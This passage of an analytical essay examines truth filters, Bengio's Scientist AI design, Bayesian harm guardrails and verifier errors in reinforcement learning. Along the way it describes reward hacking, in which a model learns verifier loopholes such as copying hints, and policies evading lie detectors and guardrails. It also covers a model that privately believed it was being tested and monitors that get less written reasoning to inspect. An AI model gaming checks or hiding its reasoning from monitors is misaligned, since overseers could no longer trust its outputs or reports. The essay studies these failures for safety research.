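Here P₀ is the prior, the beliefs held before seeing any data, and Dₙ is the n training records. The prior covers a very wide range of theories about how the world works and gives more weight to those with short descriptions.

Before training, a step called contextualisation rewrites every source as a record that is true even if the source's claims are false. Most text becomes a "communication act". For example, a record might be that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. This record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements go into the data as facts. A theory in a scientific paper counts as a communication act, so the predictor can learn from it without treating it as fact.

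The truth of each claim then becomes a hidden variable. Given a record that someone claimed x, a component called the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. It can add others, such as that the speaker belongs to a group with a shared false belief. The predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training rewards it for explaining the records well. To check x, a user asks about it in the form reserved for facts. Asking in the form used for claims would only show how likely someone is to say x, which is roughly what an ordinary language model's probabilities measure.

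Bengio and colleagues expect the hidden variable to track the truth because one fact can explain many records at once. If a compound is poisonous, that fact explains laboratory measurements, medical reports and warnings in several languages. A theory without it would have to explain each of them separately. Bengio and colleagues present this expectation as an assumption that needs testing.

The training objective reaches its minimum only when Q equals the posterior. The trainer must not reward or select a predictor for the effects its answers have in the world, which rules out training on users' approval. This training would not push a predictor to learn the persuasive falsehoods that human raters reward.

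Bengio and colleagues also define a property called epistemic caution. For a small number ρ, the predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or makes the mirror-image mistake near zero. With ρ = 0.1, an answer of 96% is a failure if the posterior is 85%. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions users ask. Caution is also measured against the posterior rather than the truth, so a predictor that gives a popular myth a probability of 97% is perfectly cautious if the posterior is 97%.

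### One popular myth, scored in different ways

Suppose 100 texts discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. It isn't, but 80 of them say it is. A language model that has learned these frequencies gives "visible" a probability of about 0.8, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the myth.

The Scientist AI data would instead contain 80 records of people claiming that the wall is visible and 20 of people denying it. The conclusion to draw from these records depends on the predictor's model of how people come to make claims. Suppose first that the sources err independently and that each is right 70% of the time. The 20 denials cancel 20 of the claims, and each of the remaining 60 multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. Even starting odds become about 10²² to 1 in favour of the myth, a much worse result than without separating claims from facts.

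Now suppose the theory allows for copying. People repeat what they have heard, so a catchy myth can become as popular as a true claim. Say that 50% of true claims and 5% of false ones end up with 80 supporters out of 100. The odds that a claim with this much support is true are then 10 to 1, or a probability of 0.91. Further repetition at the same rate would hardly change this, because it is as likely for a successful myth as for a true claim.

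Finally, suppose we add one factual record, a calculation of how small the wall would look from the Moon, and its result is 100 times as probable if the myth is false as if it is true.

| Method | Probability of "visible", claims only | Probability after adding the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Posterior, sources err independently | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Posterior, myths can spread | 0.91 | 0.09 |

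The calculation barely affects the text likelihood, because it is just one more text. If the sources are treated as independent, it makes no practical difference either, since the odds still favor the myth by 10²⁰ to 1. Only the method in the last row rejects the myth, and it requires both a realistic theory of copying and some evidence that doesn't come from people repeating one another. With the claims alone, even the realistic theory gives the myth a higher score than the language model does.

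The predictor would have to learn how often myths become popular from subjects where measurements or proofs have settled the matter. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged that such facts are missing for most topics people would want to ask about, such as history, psychology and what people want. He argued that the predictor could still use other knowledge to expose a false belief. No matter how many people said that the Earth was flat, a shared mistaken belief could explain their statements better than a flat Earth could, because it also fits everything else known about the planet.

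That argument is convincing for the shape of the Earth, which bears on many other facts, but less so for an isolated claim, such as who first said a famous line. Krestnikov's experiment adds to the doubt, because small language models usually showed no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. But those models learned by ordinary text prediction, so the result doesn't refute the Scientist AI design.

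### Where the design is incomplete

The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. If contextualisation records a false statement as a fact, no amount of contrary evidence can lower its probability, because the posterior treats every factual record as certainly true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may occur and recommend data-quality checks and greater caution. Recording statements as communication acts by default makes the errors rarer but leaves fewer facts to learn from.

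In fields with hardly any factual records, the predictor also has to generalise the meaning of "x is true" from mathematics and science. It might come to treat the phrase as meaning "well-informed people say x", which would fit most of the data almost as well but would let typical falsehoods through again. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Bengio gave reasons to doubt that the meaning would drift this way but could not completely rule it out. The paper proposes testing for the drift by asking about the same claim in both forms, and by checking whether the answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation and whether the predictor treats contradictory claims as incompatible.

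ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally instead of what a person would say. Bengio claims only a partial solution. With enough data and computing power, the predictor's confident answers should be trustworthy, but it might answer "unknown" about things it could have worked out. For a truth filter this is the better error, because the filter would reject a true statement instead of accepting a false one. However, the argument applies to an ideal limit and doesn't show how close a real predictor would come.

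Some attacks are outside the paper's scope, including questions written to mislead the predictor and training data selected to steer it. Bengio and colleagues expect some natural resistance to planted text, since a planted record is evidence only that some source made a claim. In the Great Wall example, this resistance would help if the predictor assigned a high enough probability to copying. An attacker who made 80 accounts look independent could still shift the odds toward the false claim.

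The paper also contains a safety theorem, which concerns hidden goals more than false beliefs. It considers predictors that would substantially raise the chance of a chosen harm, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. The theorem states that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but neither can be computed directly.

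The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper assumes independence only to give a sense of scale, and the assumption fails badly for typical falsehoods. If the guardrail had learned one popular but false belief about which advice is harmless, that error could cause thousands of misjudgements. The paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes that come from a lack of data. It also measures harm according to the posterior, so a danger that the posterior misses does not count. The theorem could therefore hold even if the predictor accepted a common health myth.

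The paper contains no results from a trained predictor and leaves empirical validation to future work. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise says that the team proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and to continue training existing models on the rewritten data. The second approach is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch.

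### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

An evaluator can also guard against a wrong posterior by taking into account theories that it considers unlikely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to limit the probability that an AI system's action causes harm. The paper compares the method to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, its estimate will be at least as high as the correct member's.

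Since some theories fit the data better than others, the method first drops the least plausible ones. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Consider three theories about one action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% |
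| B | 0.3 | 2% |
| C | 0.1 | 40% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 5.2%. With α = 0.05, theory C stays in the set because 0.1 is more than 0.05 × 1, so the cautious estimate is 40%. With α = 0.2, theory C drops out and the cautious estimate falls to 2%. A guardrail that blocks actions when the cautious estimate is above 10% would block this one only when α = 0.05.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate, however long the system runs. This works because data produced by the true theory seldom make that theory look very implausible. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For independent observations from an unchanging source, a simpler rule is to use the estimate from the theory with the largest product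 of posterior probability and chance of harm. After enough data, that estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the result gives no figure for how much data is needed.

The same mathematics applies to a truth filter if "harm" means that a statement is false. In the Great Wall example, the theory that a myth has spread had a posterior of 0.09 before the calculation arrived. With α = 0.05, that theory stays in the set, and the filter rejects the claim because it is certainly false under that theory. A filter that averaged over the theories and accepted anything above 0.9 would have accepted the claim. However, by the numbers in that example, the cautious filter would reject ten true claims for every myth it caught.

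Bengio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, all equally probable at the start, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

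The paper also identifies a problem with how people record harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. As long as the records are right, both predict the same data, so the evidence can't favour the first. If a record is wrong, the evidence favours the second. A truth filter has the same difficulty telling "this claim is true" from "reliable sources certify this claim". Once a typical falsehood is certified, the data support the wrong meaning. The cautious rule helps a little because it keeps both theories in the set until the first such error.

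### The objection that the truth may be missing

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on the forum LessWrong, argues that this condition makes the guarantee circular. To check the condition, a developer would have to know that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, and that is much of what the guarantee was meant to establish. According to the draft, no weaker guarantee holds if the condition fails.

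Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory is missing, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories that come closest to it in predicting the data. But a theory can predict nearly all the data well and still be wrong about a rare harm, so the objection still applies to the harm bound.

The cautious filter could fail in this way on the Great Wall myth if the system considers only theories in which sources err independently. The posterior probability that the myth is false is then about 10⁻²², far too low for any practical α to keep the theory that it is false in the set. The cautious filter therefore accepts the myth with as much confidence as the ordinary one. For typical falsehoods, the condition depends on whether the system has a good theory of how people come to share false beliefs. The Scientist AI design allows theories in any language or computer program, which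 makes it more plausible that a good one is among them, though finding it with limited computing power is a separate problem.

### Could an agent learn the estimator's loopholes?

Everything so far assumes that nobody chose the statement or action to suit the evaluator. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio asks how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The formula assumes exact posteriors, but a real system would have to approximate them with a neural network. Neural networks make mistakes that another system can exploit, as the policies did in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments.

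In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called a completely adversarial contest hopeless, because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposed avoiding the contest by using a single network as both agent and guardrail, which would answer questions about which action to take and about the probability of harm. Its developers would control the training of both parts, so they could stop the agent from optimising in areas where the guardrail is uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the guardrail would reject anything on which they were unreliable.

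This reply has some force, since an agent that is never rewarded for passing the guardrail has less opportunity to learn the guardrail's mistakes. But a policy can exploit an evaluator without adversarial intent. If the system picks the best-scoring of many actions, it will tend to pick those whose risk it has underestimated (the winner's curse). The problem could be worse if the agent and the guardrail share a network, because they would then have the same false beliefs. An agent that wrongly considered a popular remedy safe would recommend it, and the guardrail would let the recommendation through.

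The uncertainty estimate helps only if it is high where the guardrail is wrong. In ordinary language models, it is often too low when the model repeats the same wrong answer each time it is asked. A predictor trained to approximate the posterior might do better. Its developers could test this by asking it about well-known myths and checking how confident it is when it is wrong.

Joint training also doesn't cover LawZero's first intended use, which is to monitor AI systems built by other companies. Those companies would train the agents separately, often by reinforcement learning. Bengio said in the interview that such an agent might find a loophole if it had data on what the guardrail had rejected. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the guardrail's verdicts out of the agent's training, though its engineers might still select the versions of the agent that the guardrail blocked least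 often.

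## How much assurance does a pass give?

A truth filter accepts some false statements and rejects some true ones, so a pass only changes the odds that a statement is true. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true, and the filter passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It then passes 720 true answers and 40 false ones, so 94.7% of the answers that pass are true, compared with 80% without the filter.

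Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds of truth after a pass = odds before × (share of true answers that pass / share of false answers that pass)

Here the odds that a passed statement is true are 4 × (0.9 / 0.2), or 18 to 1. The 4 is the odds before filtering, which depend on the material, while the ratio in brackets depends on the filter. If the model is right only 5% of the time on a hard topic, the odds before filtering are 1 to 19, and about 81% of the passes are false even though the filter works as well as it did on the easier material.

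The ratio also depends on the kind of error. If the 200 false answers are self-consistent errors that pass as often as true answers, the filter passes 720 true and 180 false answers. The share of true answers stays at 80%, so a pass gives no extra assurance. Detectors based on agreement come close to this result on self-consistent errors. If only half the false answers are self-consistent, 110 false answers pass and 86.7% of the passes are true. A developer who had tested the filter only on errors that vary between samples would still expect 94.7%.

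In the original example, the filter passes 20% of false answers, and 5.3% of the answers it passes are false. Only the 20% rate can be applied to new material with similar kinds of errors, because the 5.3% rate also depends on how often the model is right.

### Retrying until something passes

When the filter rejects an answer, a system can generate another and try again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the formula for this. Let p be the chance that an answer is true, τ the chance that a true answer passes and f the chance that a false one does. Each try produces a true pass with probability τp and a pass of either kind with probability

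s = τp + f(1 − p)

If each try passes independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of N tries passes is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. The first answer to pass is true with probability τp / s, where τp is the chance that a single answer is true and passes. This probability is the same however many tries it took.

For a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, s is 0.045 + 0.19 = 0.235. With a single try, the user gets no answer 76.5% of the time. With 20 tries, something passes 99.5% of the time, and about 81% of the answers that pass are false. That share is the same with a single try, so retrying doesn't make a pass less reliable, but it replaces most refusals with answers that are usually false.

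When questions differ in difficulty, retrying also makes the average pass less reliable. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 833 questions out of 1,000, and a 5% chance on each of the other 167. As before, 80% of its first answers are then true. The last column of the table gives the value to the user if each true answer adds one point and each false one subtracts four.

| Tries allowed | True answers that pass | False answers that pass | Passes that are true | Value |
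|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 40 | 94.7% | 560 |
| 2 | 822 | 65 | 92.6% | 561 |
| 5 | 847 | 109 | 88.6% | 411 |
| 20 | 855 | 144 | 85.6% | 280 |

Most easy questions pass on the first or second try. After that, the system is mainly retrying hard questions, where most answers that pass are false. Increasing the number of tries from 5 to 20 adds 8 true answers and 35 false ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programs. Models wrote solutions to short programming tasks until one passed the task's published tests, which served as the filter. A larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the solution was correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the published tests contained only whole numbers.

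Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some of them, even the solutions that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With higher penalties, it could be zero. The share of false passes rose steeply with more tries for Llama-3.1-70B but much more slowly for some other models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

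Retrying is safe when false answers never pass. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, which may reject or time out on a correct proof but does not accept a wrong one. Extra tries then only use more computing time. For filters that are nearly as strict, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false passes reduce the chance of getting a true answer by at most N times the average value of f. If f is 0.1% and N is 10, the loss is at most one percentage point. With the filter in the table and 20 tries, the limit is 400 points, which is too high to guarantee anything.

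These calculations assume that each try is a fresh draw. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, the filter either accepts it on the first try or rejects it every time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that running the filter repeatedly on one answer doesn't provide independent evidence.

Some systems generate a fixed number of answers and keep the one with the highest score, which also exposes them to the winner's curse. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes theoretical work from the same year in which the average quality of the best-scoring answer may stop improving as the number of candidates grows, when the model rarely produces good answers. Accepting or rejecting candidates one at a time reduces the problem.

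### From selection to training

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a related effect, which they called overoptimisation. When a policy optimises an imperfect reward model, the true reward declines predictably as the policy moves further from its starting point. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish this from their own result, in which the model doesn't change and false passes alone set the limit.

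Newer reward models can still be fooled by gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to earn high scores from a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The resulting gibberish outscored GPT-5's reference answers at least 97.6% of the time. A perplexity filter would probably reject such text, so it could be a useful second check on this kind of reward model, but it would be much less useful against fluent falsehoods.

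The most detailed recent theory of how false passes spread during training comes from Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check called a verifier decides whether an answer earns a reward. Their verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is now the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

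reward = p

correctness = p × (1 − q)

Training raises p, the acceptance rate, but does not directly push down q, the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect. Suppose p rises from 60% to 70%. If q rises from 30% to 35%, correctness improves from 42% to 45.5%. If q rises to 45% instead, correctness falls to 38.5%, even though the reward has increased by the same amount. Moya and colleagues prove that reward hacking occurs exactly when, at some point in training, the loss from a rising q outweighs the gain from a rising p.

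Although correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, training can change the ratio between them. In the simplest case, with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, the hack's share of the accepted answers grows if it starts out more probable than the correct answer, because the model produces it more often and so receives more reward for it. If the correct answer starts at 30%, the hack at 50% and the rejected answer at 20%, one small training step moves them to about 30.6%, 53.0% and 16.4%. This matters for typical falsehoods because they start out with high probabilities.

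In a real network, many answers depend on the same parameters, so the more common answer doesn't always win. Moya and colleagues show that the share of hacks grows when the sum of two terms, hack bias and leakage, is positive. Hack bias is never negative and increases with the current share of hacks. Leakage is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, and the share of hacks falls if it is negative enough to outweigh hack bias.

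In a simulation with eight prompts, the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of answers. When 10% of the accepted answers were hacks at the start, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. But changing only the features of the rejected answers could make the decline at 30% begin early or prevent it during the plotted period. A developer therefore can't predict the outcome from the initial share of hacks alone.

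### A verifier that checks the last two digits

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that made false passes easy to count. The model had to use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, which gave a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that ended in the correct pair but was wrong earlier, so copying the hint earned the reward.

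Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, the on-policy method from the lie-detector experiment, without a KL penalty. In some runs they also audited a random sample of the accepted answers, revealing whether each one was correct.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
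|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier reward only | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audit correction | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| With audit correction | 50% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| With audit correction | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% |

Before reinforcement learning, about 44% of the accepted answers were correct. Training on the verifier's reward alone reduced that share to about 2%, while the verifier came to accept nearly every answer. The researchers designed the task to produce this result by supplying the hack in every prompt and teaching the model to use it. The experiment shows that nearly all answers can pass when very few are correct, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

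The audit correction estimates which parameter changes would make hacks more likely and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. When only a quarter of accepted answers are audited, each hack found counts four times, which makes the estimate correct on average but noisier. The correction also removes any part of the adjustment that would change the acceptance rate. This step helped the model reach high correctness sooner, but final correctness was slightly higher without it at all three levels of auditing. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

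The theory gives a limit on the share of hacks after training for a time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + D / (4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

λ is the strength of the correction, κ is how effectively it can act on the hacks, and D is the maximum push towards them from the verifier's reward. Suppose half of the accepted answers are hacks at the start, λκ is 2 and D is 0.4. The upper limit on the share of hacks falls to 11% at t = 1 and approaches 5% in the long run. It doesn't reach zero because the verifier keeps rewarding hacks while the audits discourage them.

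The guarantee assumes that audits cover every hack the policy produces and that their labels are right. Partial coverage can work, as it did in the experiment, if the audited hacks are similar enough to the others that discouraging them also discourages the rest. Wrong labels are a greater danger for typical falsehoods, since the correction won't discourage a myth that the auditors believe.

### Why the training record can't replace audits

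Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding false passes from the training logs alone, so a developer can't rely on the logs to replace expensive audits. Suppose a verifier accepts both "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The logs would be the same whichever answer was true, because the truth never affected the reward. A monitor that used only the logs would therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases, and its detection rate would equal its false alarm rate.

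The proof defines the logs to include the model's parameters, its probabilities and anything computed from them, so they cover a likelihood score based on the trained model. The proof rules out only methods that must work whichever accepted answers are true, so such a score could still help if its user had a separate reason to think that the model tends to give true answers higher probabilities. But that reason is weakest for self-consistent errors.

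The same argument applies to the KL penalty, which uses no information about truth. It does limit how far false passes can spread. If training starts from the reference model and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence K and the change in the probability of false passes satisfy

K ≤ (1 − initial acceptance rate) / β

change in false passes ≤ √(K / 2)

If the initial acceptance rate is 70% and β is 0.3 (the highest value mentioned in the lie-detector experiment), K can reach 1 and false passes can rise by up to 71 percentage points. Keeping the rise below 5 points would require β = 60, which would leave the model almost unable to learn.

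### Should the same evaluator train and check?

A developer with one good evaluator can use it as a reward to make the model more truthful, or keep it out of training to measure how truthful the model is. Using it for both makes the check much less informative. The table again uses the 1,000 answers and the original filter, which catches 160 of the 200 false ones. In one outcome, training against the filter corrects all 160. In the other, training replaces them with false answers that the filter accepts. The last column shows how many of the passes a second evaluator would also accept if it were as accurate as the original filter but made independent errors.

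| | True answers | False answers | Answers that pass | Passes that are true | Passes that the second evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | 200 | 76% | 94.7% | 86% |
| Training corrects the errors | 960 | 40 | 90% | 95.6% | 87% |
| Training disguises the errors | 800 | 200 | 92% | 78.3% | 75% |

The pass rate rises in both outcomes, and slightly more in the bad one. In the good outcome, the filter no longer improves the answers (96% of them are true before filtering), because training has already used the filter's information. A developer looking only at this filter could not tell which outcome had occurred, but could tell by also using the second evaluator. However, if the second evaluator also accepted 90% of the 160 disguised errors, it would accept 87% of the passes, the same as in the good outcome, and the developer would be wrongly reassured.

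The argument for training with an evaluator is that checking alone can't add knowledge or skill to a model. If training goes well, users get 864 true answers through the filter instead of 720. Prasad and colleagues obtained real improvements by training with probes, although most of the reduction in hallucination required the probes to keep running afterwards. Holding an evaluator back can also do harm if a worse one is used for training instead, since on-policy training against a weaker detector led to evasion in the lie-detector experiment.

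The evaluator's measured error rates are more likely to remain valid if it is used only for checking and kept out of the reward. This doesn't protect it completely, because a team can retrain its model until the check passes, just as a system can resample answers until one passes. If the team's methods produce a truthful model 5% of the time and the check has the error rates used above, about 81% of the models that pass will be untruthful.

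A developer with more than one evaluator can train on one and check with another, as Cundy and Gleave recommend for lie detectors. An evaluator with access to outside evidence seems the better choice for the reward, because a likelihood score computed from the policy changes during training and already gives high scores to many confident errors. A fixed likelihood score from a separate model could still be used to check for arbitrary mistakes with little compute. Human audits can be used for both training and checking if the developer splits them at random, uses one part to correct the training and never trains on the other.

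### What a developer would need to measure

The most relevant figure is the share of false answers among those the finished system passes. A developer has to measure it after training, with the same number of retries and the same selection rule that users will encounter, and can estimate it by auditing a random sample of passes. If 15 of 300 audited passes are false, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. If none of the 300 is false, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 audited passes, none of them false.

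A random sample may contain few examples of the most dangerous material. If 3% of passes concern health, an audit of 300 passes will include about nine health answers, too few to reliably reveal a myth that affects one health answer in twenty. The developer would need separate samples for health and other sensitive subjects, and tests on known misconceptions. Auditing some rejected answers would also help, because the developer needs them to calculate what fraction of all false answers the filter passes. Predicting how the filter will perform on harder questions requires that fraction.

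Auditors need enough time and access to sources, because hurried readers accepted many wrong answers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. The confidence limits above assume that auditors make no mistakes. If they miss half of the false answers, finding none in 300 shows only that the share of false answers is probably below about 2%.

A held-out evaluator can check far more answers than people can, and a sudden disagreement between it and the training evaluator shows where to audit next. It is most useful if it draws on different information from the training evaluator. One such evaluator could be a tool that reads the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind developed at Anthropic. One language model turns an activation into a written description,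 and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions were used to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

These descriptions are themselves fluent text, and the training doesn't directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods.

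Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for a monitor to check. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
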